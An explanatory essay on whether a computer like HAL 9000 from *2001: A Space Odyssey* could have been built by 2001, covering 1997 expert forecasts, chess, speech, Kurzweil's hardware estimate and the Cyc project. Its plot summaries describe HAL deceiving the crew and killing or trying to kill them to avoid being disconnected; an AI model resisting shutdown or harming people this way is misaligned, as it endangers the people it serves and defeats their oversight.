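# Could a HAL 9000 have been built by 2001? The claim, the evidence, and how expectations have changed since 1997

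## What could HAL do, and what does it mean to ask whether it could have been built?

HAL 9000 is the computer that runs the spaceship Discovery in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Stanley Kubrick's 1968 film and Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year. It talks with the crew, watches them through cameras, flies the ship toward the outer planets and keeps three hibernating scientists alive. When the two waking astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, consider disconnecting it, HAL tries to kill all five. Garfinkel (1997) writes in the *Wired* article *2001 Double Take* that Kubrick and Clarke tried to make HAL as advanced as they thought a computer could plausibly be in 2001.

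Computer scientists took HAL seriously enough to judge their own field by it. In the novel, HAL starts operating on 12 January 1997, and when that day came, The Independent (1997) described HAL as the standard against which people measure technological progress. Nothing like HAL existed, and researchers disagreed about why. Some thought that more work or a better idea would have produced one. Whether they were right depends on what HAL does in the story and on how broadly we interpret "could".

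### HAL's abilities, scene by scene

HAL's most obvious ability is unrestricted conversation. When a BBC newsreader interviews it in the film, it answers questions about its duties and outlook with more animation than the astronauts show. Later it asks Bowman whether he has doubts about the mission. Modemac points out in *2001 and Beyond the Infinite* that HAL already knows the mission's secret purpose by then, so it must be steering the conversation toward some end of its own.

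Poole plays chess with HAL and loses in a scene that lasts about thirty seconds. Murray Campbell, one of the builders of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, analyzed the game in *HAL Origins*, a text drawn from the 1997 essay collection *HAL's Legacy*. Kubrick took the moves from a game that two undistinguished players fought in Hamburg in 1913. HAL sets a trap that a stronger opponent would have turned against it, which suggests that it knows how well Poole plays. It later chooses a winning move although another would have forced checkmate one move sooner. Campbell concluded that HAL plays as people do, unlike the programs of the 1990s, which searched millions of positions and assumed the best reply every time. In the novel, HAL could win every game, but its makers programmed it to win only half, for the sake of morale.

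HAL relies on sight in two scenes. In the first, Bowman shows HAL some pencil sketches, and HAL recognises Dr Hunter, one of the hibernating scientists, and tells Bowman that his drawing has improved. To do this, HAL must match a few lines on paper to a man's face and compare the sketch with earlier ones. In the second, Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a space pod, out of HAL's hearing, to discuss disconnecting it, and HAL reads their lips. HAL later tells Bowman that it "could see your lips move", according to the dialogue on a University of Illinois course page. Clarke thought that no computer would ever be able to read lips, because the image of a speaker's mouth holds too little information. According to Garfinkel, the scene was included only because Kubrick insisted on it for dramatic effect.

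HAL also runs the ship. In the novel it monitors oxygen pressure, temperature, hull leakage and radiation, corrects the ship's course and watches over the hibernating crew. This is the least mysterious part of its work, and in the plot it is separable from the rest. Bowman disables HAL by pulling out the units that serve its higher functions, but he leaves the automatic regulators working because the ship could not function without them.

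HAL's planning is much harder to separate from its other abilities. *HAL Origins* lists four of HAL's plans: to test whether an antenna part is really faulty, to navigate, to search for extraterrestrial life around Jupiter and to kill the crew. Such plans require a machine to break a goal into smaller ones, anticipate obstacles and backtrack when a step fails. One scene in the novel shows HAL using many abilities at once. Bowman orders it to hand over control of the hibernation chambers. HAL argues that he need not trouble himself, hears in his voice that he is upset, and cites a rule under which the computer takes command if the crew are incapacitated. HAL gives way when Bowman threatens to disconnect it, but minutes later it opens the airlock doors and empties the ship of air.

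Finally, HAL expresses feeling. It professes enthusiasm for the mission, and as Bowman dismantles it, it tells him that it is afraid. The film's astronauts admit that they cannot tell whether the emotions are real or a device to make HAL easier to talk to. Clarke's narrator goes further, mentioning the moment when HAL's consciousness dawned and ascribing to it something that in a human being would be guilt. Whether a machine can feel fear is a question about consciousness, which an engineer need not settle to determine whether a machine can speak and act as HAL does.

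HAL is a single system that does all of this and moves freely between these abilities, unlike a collection of clever devices. A HAL-level machine is therefore a single system that converses, perceives, plans and reasons across all the subjects HAL handles in the story.

HAL gives its activation date as 12 January 1992 in the film, but the year is 1997 in the novel. *The HAL 9000 Computer and the Vision of 2001* (Stork, 2001) opens by quoting the novel's line. David Stork, a pattern recognition researcher, edited *HAL's Legacy* and worked with Clarke on it. The usual explanation is that Kubrick wanted HAL to have lived longer so that its death would be more moving, while Clarke thought nobody would send a nine-year-old computer on the most demanding voyage in history. Clarke's reason is better supported, because *HAL Origins* presents it as his own view. The claim about Kubrick's motive is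 a guess, which Garfinkel qualifies with "presumably".

### Why 2001 seemed a reasonable date

Forecasts of machine intelligence by the year 2000 go back to Turing (1950). *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* replaced the question whether machines can think with a game in which a person exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and must decide whether that partner is a human being or a machine. Turing forecast that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of deciding correctly after five minutes. In a 2018 essay on the history of the field, the roboticist Rodney Brooks reverses the figure, giving the machine a 70 per cent chance of fooling the person, and takes Turing to have expected a machine that thinks as well as a human by 2000. The five-minute game requires less than that, and much less than HAL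 does in Clarke's novel, where it easily passes a "prolonged" version of the test and lives with its questioners for months.

Turing also estimated that about 128 megabytes of memory, in Brooks's conversion, would be enough, and that sixty programmers could write the program in fifty years. The founders of the field were no less confident. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Their proposal gave artificial intelligence its name and started from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They conceded that the computers of the day, which had at most a few tens of kilobytes of memory, might be too slow and too small, but they thought the greater obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of them.

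By the time Kubrick was preparing his film, some of these researchers had put dates on their predictions. Herbert Simon, who with Allen Newell had contributed to the Dartmouth plans, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. These predictions pointed to 1985 and the 1990s, so a HAL in 2001 was, if anything, cautious. Chess encouraged the same optimism. The best program of 1968 played only as well as an average tournament player, but Campbell recalls that many computer scientists thought a world-class machine would not take long.

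The optimism had limits. Much of the period's work took place in the "blocks world", a simplified setting in which programs reasoned about stacking toy blocks. Brooks maintains that researchers chose it because they could make progress there with the tools they had, and that they did not believe general intelligence was near.

Kubrick consulted Minsky on whether a talking, sentient computer was plausible by 2001, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Minsky, Marvin*. In a 2011 interview, Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, Minsky recalled answering that by then computers would have very good voices but probably would not understand very well what they were saying. If he remembered correctly, the film's adviser doubted that computers would understand language well, and most of HAL's other abilities depend on that. His recollection is hard to reconcile with what he published in 1967,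 and he gave it more than forty years later, when he knew how things had turned out.

### Two ways of making a machine intelligent

The forecasts were about results, and they left open how anyone would get them. Two approaches had existed from the beginning.

In symbolic AI, people write facts and rules in a formal language, and a program draws conclusions from them. A program might be given the rule that the dead stay dead, and could then conclude from Frank Poole's death that he will not answer the radio tomorrow. Early theorem-proving programs worked this way. A conversation like HAL's is difficult to produce with this approach because it draws on an immense number of such facts, which everyone assumes and hardly anyone states. Researchers call them common-sense knowledge.

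In a learned system, people write a procedure for adjusting numbers until the program's output fits a body of examples, rather than writing rules for the behaviour itself. A neural network is a learned system in which the numbers are weights on the connections between simple units, arranged in layers. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. To train a network to recognise faces, an engineer feeds it a photograph, compares the name it outputs with the right one, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Brooks dates the invention of neural networks to 1943, and the Dartmouth proposal included them among its topics.

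Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ. The term is newer than the goal, which Brooks says nearly all researchers in the field have shared since the 1950s. The requirements for AGI and for a HAL-level machine overlap but differ. HAL reads lips and runs a spaceship, which a definition of AGI may not require. But HAL never has to write a novel or run a company, so a machine could do everything HAL does and still fall short of AGI.

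In chapter 16 of *2001*, Clarke clearly attributes HAL's intelligence to learning, although its name, short for "Heuristically programmed ALgorithmic computer", sounds like symbolic AI. Clarke describes three breakthroughs, about twenty years apart. In the 1940s, vacuum tubes made the first computers possible. In the 1960s, microelectronics made it clear that a machine as intelligent as a man need be no bigger than an office desk, if anyone knew how to build it. In the 1980s, "Minsky and Good" showed how neural networks could be generated automatically, in accordance with any learning program. Engineers could then grow an artificial brain much as a human brain develops, but nobody would ever know the details of the result, which were millions of times too complex to understand. HAL learned English in a few weeks of "electronic childhood", then trained for the mission as the astronauts did,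 but faster and without sleep.

Clarke built this out of ideas that were current at the time. The Good he mentions is the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1959) had argued that it may be possible to copy the brain's structure without understanding it, and had pointed to the Perceptron, an early neural network by Frank Rosenblatt. The chapter jokes that unskilled labour can make organic brains more easily, and Good (1966) reports a similar remark by B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that it is easier to construct human brains "by the usual method". Turing had also suggested in 1948 that a machine might acquire its abilities from its surroundings and a teacher.

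### Three claims in one sentence

Nearly every contributor to *HAL's Legacy* agreed that artificial intelligence is possible in principle. That would still be true if the first HAL-level machine arrived in the year 3000, so it is of little use in judging whether HAL could have been built by 2001. This stronger claim can mean at least three things, which call for different evidence.

The effort claim is that the methods of the 1990s would have been enough with more labour or money. Evidence for it would be a system built with those methods whose range kept growing as people put in more work. The growth would have to be fast enough to reach HAL's breadth at a price some government or company could have paid. A large and patient project that levelled off far below that breadth would be evidence against it. The total amount of labour in the field proves little either way. Brooks put it at a million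 person-years or more between 1956 and 2018, against the 3,000 that Turing's estimate implies, but researchers divided that work among dozens of specialities, and some of it came after 2001. *HAL Origins* contains a flat denial, from 1997, that any change in funding or insight could still produce HAL by 2001. That rules out a four-year rush, but not an effort that began in 1970.

The equipment claim is that someone who knew the methods of a later period could have built HAL with the computers and data of the time. Calculation can test much of this claim. The relevant quantities are the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a system with HAL's abilities, the number that the machines of 2001 could have performed in a few years, and the amount of text, speech and imagery that existed in computer-readable form. The finished system would also have had to run fast enough to hold a conversation,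 which is a separate and usually much smaller demand. Researchers can also test the claim by experiment, applying current methods within the limits of a 2001 computer and a 2001 collection of data to see what the equipment could have done.

The idea claim is that HAL was missing some insight that a person could have had sooner. Clarke's novel follows this pattern, with the hardware ready in the 1960s and the necessary work by Minsky and Good coming two decades later. The real Minsky also came to blame the delay more on the direction of research than on a lack of machines. To support the claim, one would have to name the idea, show that it brought rapid progress once people took it up, and show that nothing else had held them back. If somebody had the idea early, tried it, and put it aside because the computers were too slow, that would suggest that the equipment was the real constraint.

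The idea claim therefore depends on the equipment claim. If HAL needed more computing power than the world had in 2001, an earlier insight would have produced a better theory but not HAL. The equipment claim does not depend on the idea claim, because the machines of 2001 might have been powerful enough for a method that nobody at the time had a reasonable prospect of finding. In that case, only someone who already knew what came later could have built HAL.

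## What did researchers in 1997 expect?

Computer scientists used HAL's fictional birthday as an occasion to compare the film with real machines. David Stork asked more than a dozen specialists how close real computers came to HAL, and MIT Press published their answers in sixteen chapters as *HAL's Legacy*. The book came out in October 1996, according to Stork's announcement of a January 1997 talk at Stanford University, also titled *HAL's Legacy* (1997). *Dave, My Mind Is Going* (1996), in Publishers Weekly, reported that by December the press had also launched a web edition with some chapters in full.

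Garfinkel's *Wired* article followed in January 1997. It drew on the book, but Garfinkel also questioned researchers in university and company laboratories and added his own forecast for most skills. On 12 January, Stork, Campbell, Minsky and Rosalind Picard, who worked on computers and emotion, spoke to an overflow crowd at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Minsky told the audience that no computer was as smart as an average four-year-old at "putting things together", according to MIT News' *Scientists, fans mark HAL's birthday*.

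HAL names Urbana as its birthplace, so the University of Illinois held its own celebration, Cyberfest '97, in March. The University of Illinois Archives' *The Birth of the Computer Age at Illinois* traces the planning back three years and lists a forum with researchers from IBM and Carnegie Mellon University, a symposium on artificial intelligence and a webcast interview with Clarke. *"2001" fills the theater*, a local report of the screening, cites the critic Roger Ebert as saying that Kubrick had insisted on 1992 as HAL's year of birth and refused to take part.

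Opinions at the university varied widely. Kawa's *HAL to miss birthday* quotes a graduate student who thought a computer like HAL was possible with existing technology and a teaching assistant who expected it to arrive a couple of hundred years late. Larry Smarr, who directed the university's supercomputing centre, said at Cyberfest that undergraduates of 2020 would have a very good chance of creating HAL, according to *Open the Pod Bay Doors, HAL* (Dr. Dobb's, 2001). In *HAL Isn't Here?* (1997), his remarks at the same festival, Wolfram called HAL's absence an accident and said that ordinary computers were already powerful enough.

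### Who forecast what

The table lists the dated forecasts and a few undated ones that were definite enough to compare. Where a forecaster gave a number of years, the date in brackets is that many years after 1997. Two of the sources, *How close are we to creating HAL on Earth?* (Arthur, 1996) and *Review of HAL's Legacy* (Hubbard, 1997), are newspaper and journal accounts of the book.

| Forecaster | Forecast | When | Source |
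|---|---|---|---|
| David Stork | A machine at HAL's level | No chance by 2001 | *HAL Origins* |
| Murray Campbell | A computer with HAL's capabilities | Decades away | *HAL Origins* |
| Marvin Minsky | Something like HAL | 4 to 400 years (2001 to 2397) | Hubbard |
| Roger Schank | HAL as the film shows it | Never | Arthur |
| Larry Smarr | HAL, built by the undergraduates of 2020 | After 2020 | Dr. Dobb's |
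| Simson Garfinkel | A sentient machine | No sooner than 30 years (2027) | Garfinkel |
| Ray Kurzweil | A computer with the raw speed of a human brain | About 2020 | *HAL Origins* |
| Ray Kurzweil | A map of the brain's circuitry | By 2050 | *HAL Origins* |
| Douglas Lenat | Cyc learning English unsupervised | 2001, as a hope | Garfinkel |
| Simson Garfinkel | Understanding of language, with common sense | 10 to 30 years (2007 to 2027) | Garfinkel |
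| David Stork | Describing any scene in words | Among the last tasks to fall | *HAL Origins* |
| Azriel Rosenfeld | Reliable recognition of facial expressions, some gestures and many objects | 2001 | Hubbard |
| Ray Kurzweil | Dictation of continuous speech on any subject | About 2000 | *HAL Origins* |
| Simson Garfinkel | Speech recognition at HAL's level | 2001 | Garfinkel |
| Simson Garfinkel | Natural-sounding synthetic speech | 5 years (2002) | Garfinkel |
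| Simson Garfinkel | The gist of a conversation from lipreading | 10 years (2007) | Garfinkel |

Forecasts for single skills mostly fall within ten years of 1997, while those for the whole machine range from decades to never. Minsky's range is too wide to be of much use as a forecast. Dr. Dobb's notes that it resembles one John McCarthy gave in the 1960s. If so, thirty years of research had done little to narrow the range.

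The same magazine misquotes Campbell by inserting the word "chess" into his sentence, which makes him seem to expect that a chess computer of HAL's quality is decades away. Campbell's chapter compares HAL's general intelligence with Deep Blue's lack of it, and his original sentence is about all of HAL's capabilities.

Garfinkel's forecasts are not quite consistent. He expected synthetic speech to take five years, but he also wrote that a breakthrough in it would require a better understanding of language, which he expected to take ten to thirty. The researchers he interviewed agreed that speech depended on understanding. Kim Silverman, who led research on speech synthesis at Apple, told him that how people say a sentence depends on what it means, why they are saying it and what the listener already knows. Nobody quoted in the article suggested that a machine might learn to sound natural without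 understanding anything.

### Narrow skills and open-ended ones

In the book's first chapter, Stork attributes the uneven progress to how easily people could specify each task. Computers had matched or passed HAL wherever a task was narrow and easy to specify, but they fell far short in language understanding and common sense, where the possibilities are practically limitless and hard to specify.

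Chess is an easy task to specify because the rules fix the legal moves and checkmate defines success. A program can therefore list the possible moves, the replies to them and so on for several moves ahead, score each resulting position, and work backward, assuming that each side will choose its best move. Five moves by each side lead to trillions of positions, but a shortcut called alpha-beta reduces the number to millions by skipping lines of play that cannot affect the decision. Faster hardware then improves play almost automatically. Campbell reports that each fivefold increase in speed added about 200 points to a program's rating as it approached master level. In February 1996 Deep Blue, which examined close to 100 million positions a second, won its first game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match.

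Even in this small world, Deep Blue had trouble with anything that a player has to reason out. It ended the last game of the match a pawn ahead, with all its pieces trapped. A human player can see that a piece will never get out, but the program could detect the danger only once it came within range of its search, and by then it was too late. Kasparov later showed the IBM team a position where he was certain Black would eventually give checkmate, though he could not say in how many moves. Deep Blue searched for several minutes and did not find the checkmate.

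Speech recognition followed the same pattern. Kurzweil's chapter described three desirable properties of a speech recogniser: a large vocabulary, the ability to understand a stranger, and the ability to follow speech without pauses between words. In 1991 a buyer could have any one of these, and by 1997 any two. HAL has all three. Kurzweil played some of Bowman's lines to his company's program, which had to pick each phrase from forty thousand possibilities. It recognised every one he reported, including the word "HAL" spoken five times in growing distress. He concluded that, apart from the need for pauses, his field had already created HAL. The test strongly favoured the program, because the lines were single words or short phrases and Kurzweil had trained it on two of the phrases beforehand, though not on the actor's voice. He conceded that a newer version, which obeyed spoken commands for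 editing text, would probably answer "Command not understood" to a request to open the pod bay doors.

The difficulty is how much a listener has to know. In 1963 the linguist Susumu Kuno gave a grammar program the sentence "Time flies like an arrow" and got four readings, including one in which insects called time flies are fond of arrows. To reject that reading, a program needs the information that no such insects exist. Another researcher, Ken Church, found a sentence with more than two million grammatical readings. Programmers can supply most of the knowledge needed to choose between readings when the subject is a chess game or a medical report, but for conversation on any subject they would have to supply all of it.

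Vision researchers told Garfinkel much the same. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon thought he could write a program to notice that Bowman had gone outside without his space helmet, if someone told him what the helmet looked like. But his programs could recognise only a particular helmet, not helmets in general. Tomaso Poggio of MIT already had a program that recognised faces in line drawings and measured how closely a sketch matched a stored template, which is a fair part of what HAL does with Bowman's sketches.

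In *HAL Origins*, Stork imagined a computer that could describe any scene, such as a fishing village in the evening or a crowded railway station. He expected this ability to come late because it would require solving the open-ended problems of vision and language and then combining the solutions. His forecast assumes that the two problems must first be solved separately, but he gave no separate argument for that assumption.

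Stork's division is not entirely consistent. He counted speech and planning among the skills in which machines had caught up, but a few pages earlier he had called planning hard and said that current computers were not particularly good at it. He also told The News-Gazette that most computer speech sounded halting and artificial (*HAL's abilities sometimes exceed computer reality*, 1997). His examples make more sense as a division within each skill, because machines could recognise speech, identify objects and make plans in restricted settings but failed in unrestricted ones.

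Garfinkel argued instead that if people can teach a skill, they can probably program it, and that the tasks programmers can't automate are those people perform without knowing how. That explains the difficulty of common sense well, but it doesn't fit the history of chess. People do teach chess, yet programmers spent years trying to copy the way strong players think and made little progress. They succeeded after 1973, when they gave up the human method and relied on search. For that they needed a clear definition of winning, which supports Stork's account.

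Narrow skills could also save money. After more than forty years of research, AT&T's telephone system recognised six words and phrases, including "collect", "operator" and "yes". Garfinkel put the saving at about 150 million dollars a year.

### What Schank and Dennett thought was missing

Roger Schank, who directed the Institute for the Learning Sciences at Northwestern University, based his chapter on HAL's refusal to let Bowman back into the ship. HAL says it is afraid it can't do that, when it means that it won't. Arthur quotes Schank's explanation that HAL must already have experienced conflicts between its own goals and other people's, and have learned to be polite about them. No computer had had such experiences, and Schank concluded that HAL could never exist.

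Hubbard reports a seemingly opposite answer from Schank, who also asked whether anyone could immediately build a genuine computer that could hold the conversations HAL holds, and said yes. The two answers are compatible because Schank wanted to build "local experts", programs that knew a great deal about one subject and very little about anything else. Such a program might manage any single conversation of HAL's, but none could manage all of them, so Schank's answer for a HAL-level machine was no.

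His working examples included CYRUS, a program he and his students wrote at Yale in the late 1970s. It read news reports about the American Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, stored the facts and answered questions in English. Later his institute built training systems for companies, which answered an employee's question by playing a matching story from among many recorded ones. Garfinkel found that using them felt like talking to a videodisc player. Stork thought that a large stock of canned stories, each triggered by a suitable question, would reproduce some of HAL's talk and might fool an unsuspecting listener. But he thought such demonstrations revealed more about the gullibility of listeners than about machine intelligence.

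Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, wanted a computer to explore the world and learn from what happened. His example was Cog, a humanoid robot with cameras for eyes that MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory was then building. Its makers planned to take it through "an embodied infancy and childhood", in which it would handle real objects and get to know people. Dennett and Schank largely agreed that real computers lacked what HAL had, a past in which it had learned how to deal with things and people. Dennett wanted to give a machine such a past, but Schank thought the lack of one was a reason to stop trying to build HAL.

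Dennett mainly discussed whether HAL is guilty of murder, but his answer also bears on breadth. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, a draft of the chapter, Dennett (1996) observes that a chess computer cannot even think of cheating. It can do nothing blameworthy because it can only play chess. HAL can deceive and kill because it acts in the same world as the crew and has attitudes to their wishes and its own, which Dennett considered necessary for moral responsibility. Stork said his views were close to Dennett's and to those of Lenat, who wanted to supply the missing knowledge by hand, though Stork would have placed a somewhat different emphasis on learning.

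### Kurzweil's calculation

Kurzweil agreed that 1997 was too early for HAL and that 2001 would be too, but he blamed a shortage of computing power. He is the only contributor known to have quantified the shortage. He estimated that the human brain has 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion in all. If each connection performs 200 calculations a second, the brain performs about 2 × 10¹⁶ a second, give or take a factor of a hundred or so. The best specialised machines of the time could simulate about 2 × 10⁹ such calculations a second, which was too slow by a factor of ten million.

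Kurzweil used a form of Moore's law in which the density and speed of computer chips double every eighteen months. A factor of ten million takes a little over 23 doublings, so at that rate the gap would have closed in about 35 years, around 2032. Kurzweil argued that chips would have both more processors and faster ones, and that these gains multiply, which halves the doubling time to nine months and brings the date forward to about 2014. He allowed two decades and wrote 2020. The evidence in his chapter is closer to the eighteen-month rate. He reported that a dollar bought sixteen thousand times as much memory as in about 1976, which is a doubling about every seventeen months. His uncertainty about the brain's speed shifts the date by five years either way at the nine-month rate, and by ten at the eighteen-month rate.

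He thought speed would not be enough, because a brain's organisation matters even more than its capacity, so he proposed copying that organisation. Researchers could scan parts of a brain, learn how its regions are wired and design neural networks the same way, as the company Synaptics had already done with a chip modelled on the retina. More ambitiously, they could record every connection in one person's brain, memories included, and recreate the whole on a computer. He expected researchers to map the circuitry in the first half of the twenty-first century.

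This plan avoids the difficulty Stork identified, because nobody would have to specify what common sense is. Stork objected that a copied brain would tell researchers little about how brains learn or represent anything. That is true, but it does not show that the copy would not work. The plan is weaker on scanning. Kurzweil called his projection a modest extrapolation of existing technology, but by his own account scanners at the time could make out single cell bodies, and a full copy would require measuring the strength of each connection between them.

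Stork told Garfinkel that a few hundred networked supercomputers could do HAL's work, but that the field had not got the organisation, programming and learning right. David Kuck, who wrote the chapter on supercomputers, thought that engineers could soon build a machine of HAL's size and power. The contributors therefore disagreed about whether the hardware of the time was adequate, and only Kurzweil's side offered a calculation that readers could check.

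### How optimistic were the 1990s?

Readers of the same chapters came away with different impressions. Hubbard, a linguist who taught English to foreign students, thought the contributors were succeeding faster than most people realised, and that language teachers should prepare for conversation with virtual tutors within a few years. Arthur, writing for a British newspaper, concluded that nobody was anywhere near combining HAL's abilities in one machine. Both were right about the evidence they had chosen, because Hubbard wanted a tutor for a limited subject and Arthur was asking about a machine with all of HAL's abilities.

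Reviewers generally liked the book. In *HAL's Legacy*, Yee (1997) noted serious disagreements about the long-term outlook and wrote that Clarke and Kubrick's mistakes about HAL reflected the discipline's failed predictions more than their own errors. A Metroactive critic complained that HAL was a distraction, because some contributors evidently had little to say about the film. The book also led to a television documentary, whose makers recorded 29 interviews, according to the Computer History Museum's *Interview footage from 2001*.

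The contributors agreed only loosely that artificial intelligence is possible in principle. Kurzweil complained in his chapter that some of his fellow contributors expected machines never to achieve certain human abilities, including the deep understanding of language that HAL appears to have. Few contributors thought HAL was near, even if it was possible. Stork expected the problems of meaning and common sense to occupy science for many decades. Lenat was the most hopeful of those who gave dates. He hoped that by 2001 a program could begin to educate itself. In 1983 he had believed that ten years would be enough to reach that point.

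The group was not a fair sample of the field. Stork chose them, and nearly all had been deeply influenced by the film when they were younger, so they were probably more hopeful about HAL than their colleagues were. Wolfram told the Cyberfest audience that he knew of no serious researcher who was trying to build a machine that thinks like HAL. The confident forecasts about speech may also be biased, because they came largely from people who sold speech software. Kurzweil and Janet Baker, the president of the rival company Dragon Systems, both told Garfinkel that commercial programs for continuous speech were two or three years away. Both said they had such systems in their laboratories, but neither company would demonstrate one to him.

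When Garfinkel started his article, he believed real breakthroughs were five to ten years away. After talking to the researchers, he still expected some breakthroughs in that time, but he doubted they would lead to a sentient machine for another thirty years.

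## Could HAL have been built by writing common sense down?

Douglas Lenat was the most hopeful of the 1997 forecasters who gave dates. He had been trying to make his forecast come true since 1984, when he began Cyc, a project in which he and his staff wrote common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Cyc started at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and Lenat's company Cycorp took it over in 1995. Probably no other project put as much labour into making a machine generally intelligent, so Cyc is the best available test of the effort claim.

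Lenat told Garfinkel that almost everything separating HAL from a PC running Windows 95 depended on understanding, which in turn depended on the knowledge all people share. One of his examples of this knowledge was that people cannot do anything deliberate while asleep. HAL would need such facts both to care for the crew members and to work out how to get rid of them.

### Why the knowledge had to come first

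Before Cyc, Lenat tried to build a program that learned by itself. For his doctorate he wrote AM, the Automatic Mathematician, which made experimental changes to itself and kept the interesting ones. Over hundreds of runs it arrived at addition, multiplication and prime numbers. According to Garfinkel, it always stopped working after a few hours because it had changed a part of itself that it needed, and Lenat concluded that learning takes more than trial and error. In a 1994 Wired interview, *CYC-O*, he recalled noticing in about 1983 that nearly every branch of artificial intelligence was hitting "the same brick wall", a lack of common sense.

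The problem was plain in expert systems, which imitate a specialist by applying if-then rules. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) called them brittle because they fail on problems their builders did not foresee. Suppose a medical program has the rule that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have X?" and the patient says yes, then the patient has X. The rule fails when X is something people lie about, such as insanity in the family. A programmer can add an exception, but must then list every embarrassing condition and revise the list as attitudes change.

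The rule seems sensible to human readers because they know what doctors, patients and questions are. To show how little information the program has, Lenat and colleagues rewrote the rule with arbitrary labels, as "if the result of F083(A, B, C) was D, conclude F002(B, C)." Unlike an expert system, a doctor who is stuck can use general knowledge, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once, or borrow from a distant subject, perhaps by treating the disease as an enemy to contain.

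The same shortage explained why machines learned so badly. Lenat and his co-authors borrowed Marvin Minsky's observation that people usually learn a new thing by finding something similar they already know and noting the differences. A machine that knows almost nothing has little to compare new things with, so it can't learn much. They therefore proposed that people first enter a broad foundation of knowledge by hand. The machine would then learn "from strength", eventually by reading and conversation.

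The reason given in 1985 for not letting the system read from the start was that programs could extract practically nothing from raw text. Lenat (1995) added that the most basic facts are unlikely to appear in print at all. For example, you have to be awake to eat, you can't remember events that haven't happened yet, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Nobody puts such facts in a textbook, because readers would find them confusing or insulting. The case for entering knowledge by hand depends heavily on this point, but a fact that no author states may still leave traces in what authors write, as the later success of language models suggests.

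### How Cyc reaches a conclusion

In 1985, Cyc stored its knowledge in frames. A frame is a record for one concept, with labelled slots for its properties and relations to other concepts. Lenat and colleagues used the medical rule to show what a network of frames could do.

The person entering the rule has to tell Cyc only that asking something in an interview is a kind of querying. Cyc already has frames connecting querying to communicating and remembering, and these list conditions for success. The listener must understand the message, the speaker must want to convey it, and the memory must be accurate. When someone asks how the interview could fail, Cyc finds no ready-made answer. It therefore assembles the steps of an interview from the more general frames, collects the conditions for each step and negates them. This gives six exceptions:

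- the patient misunderstood the question;
- the doctor did not really want to ask it;
- the doctor misunderstood the reply;
- the patient did not want to give the true answer;
- the patient misremembered;
- the doctor misremembered what the answer meant.

The list includes the lying patient, although nobody has told Cyc about embarrassing illnesses. Other general knowledge can shorten the list. For instance, doctors provide a service to their patients, so they are unlikely to ask misleading questions. This worked example used a handful of frames. It shows that the method can produce sensible exceptions, but not how often it would do so among a million entries.

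Cyc's developers later adopted a language based on formal logic, in which each entry, or assertion, is a formula. A programmer could write the rule that the dead stay dead like this:

For every x and all times t and u: if Dead(x, t) and t is earlier than u, then Dead(x, u).

An inference engine is a program that combines such formulas to draw conclusions. Given that Frank Poole is dead on Tuesday, it can derive that he is dead on Wednesday. Each conclusion comes with the chain of assertions that led to it, so a person can check the reasoning.

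A large collection of facts will contain contradictions, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Cyc's developers dealt with this by dividing the assertions into local contexts, which they called microtheories. For example, one context could hold the film's assertion that HAL started operating in 1992, another the novel's assertion that it started in 1997, and a third the real-world assertion that no such computer existed. The engine uses only the assertions in the context of the question and in the more general contexts above it, so it never uses these three together.

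Lenat's best-known demonstration used two sentences: "Fred saw the planes flying over Zürich" and "Fred saw the mountains flying over Zürich". Grammar allows two readings of each, because either Fred or the things he saw could be flying. Garfinkel reports that Cyc picked the planes in the first sentence and Fred in the second. For the second sentence, the program needs the facts that mountains stay where they are and that a person can fly as a passenger, which together rule out the reading in which the mountains fly. In the first sentence, Fred could have been flying too, so the program can't choose the planes just by excluding impossible readings. It also needs a way to prefer one possible reading over another.

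The pair is about as simple as such questions get. Two decades later, Ernest Davis, a New York University computer scientist who studies common-sense reasoning, reviewed the published demonstrations. His *Evaluating CYC* (2016) called their number "astonishingly small" and noted that most only looked up what kind of thing a word refers to and checked whether a verb accepts that kind of thing. The mountains example works exactly this way. A conversation like HAL's, in which a speaker says he can't when he means he won't, requires much more.

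### An encyclopedia in ten years

Under the 1985 plan, a small group of researchers would encode about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Ten to fifty less specialised workers would then enter the other 30,000 or so by copying the closest article already encoded and editing the copy. To encode Britannia metal, for instance, a worker would copy the pewter article and change what differed.

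For each article, the researchers wrote down what it stated and then everything its author assumed the reader knew. Their first article was three sentences about coke, the fuel. Its unstated assumptions included that half a piece of coke is still coke, that people use fuels for the energy stored in them, and that industry runs a process only if its output is worth more than its inputs. The last assumption surprised Lenat and colleagues, who had not expected common sense to include so much economics. Short statements could also be ambiguous in ways the researchers noticed only when encoding them. "Grebes have small wings" had six possible meanings, depending on whether the wings were small for an aquatic bird, relative to the rest of the grebe, or by some other standard.

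Sometimes the assumptions were needed to connect two sentences. John McCarthy gave the example "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers at once that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. To justify that inference, the researchers added facts about how news of famous people spreads, then facts about why people pass news on, and finally a tree of human goals with survival and emotional well-being at the top.

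The amount of work in the project depended on whether such chains would keep growing. The researchers found that the chains ended quickly, in basic facts about motivation, economics and everyday physics, which later articles could reuse. In late 1985 an average new article still needed dozens of new common-sense frames. The researchers guessed that after the first few thousand articles the rate would settle at about one new frame for every ten articles. At that rate the last 25,000 articles would need about 2,500 new frames, compared with more than half a million at the 1985 rate.

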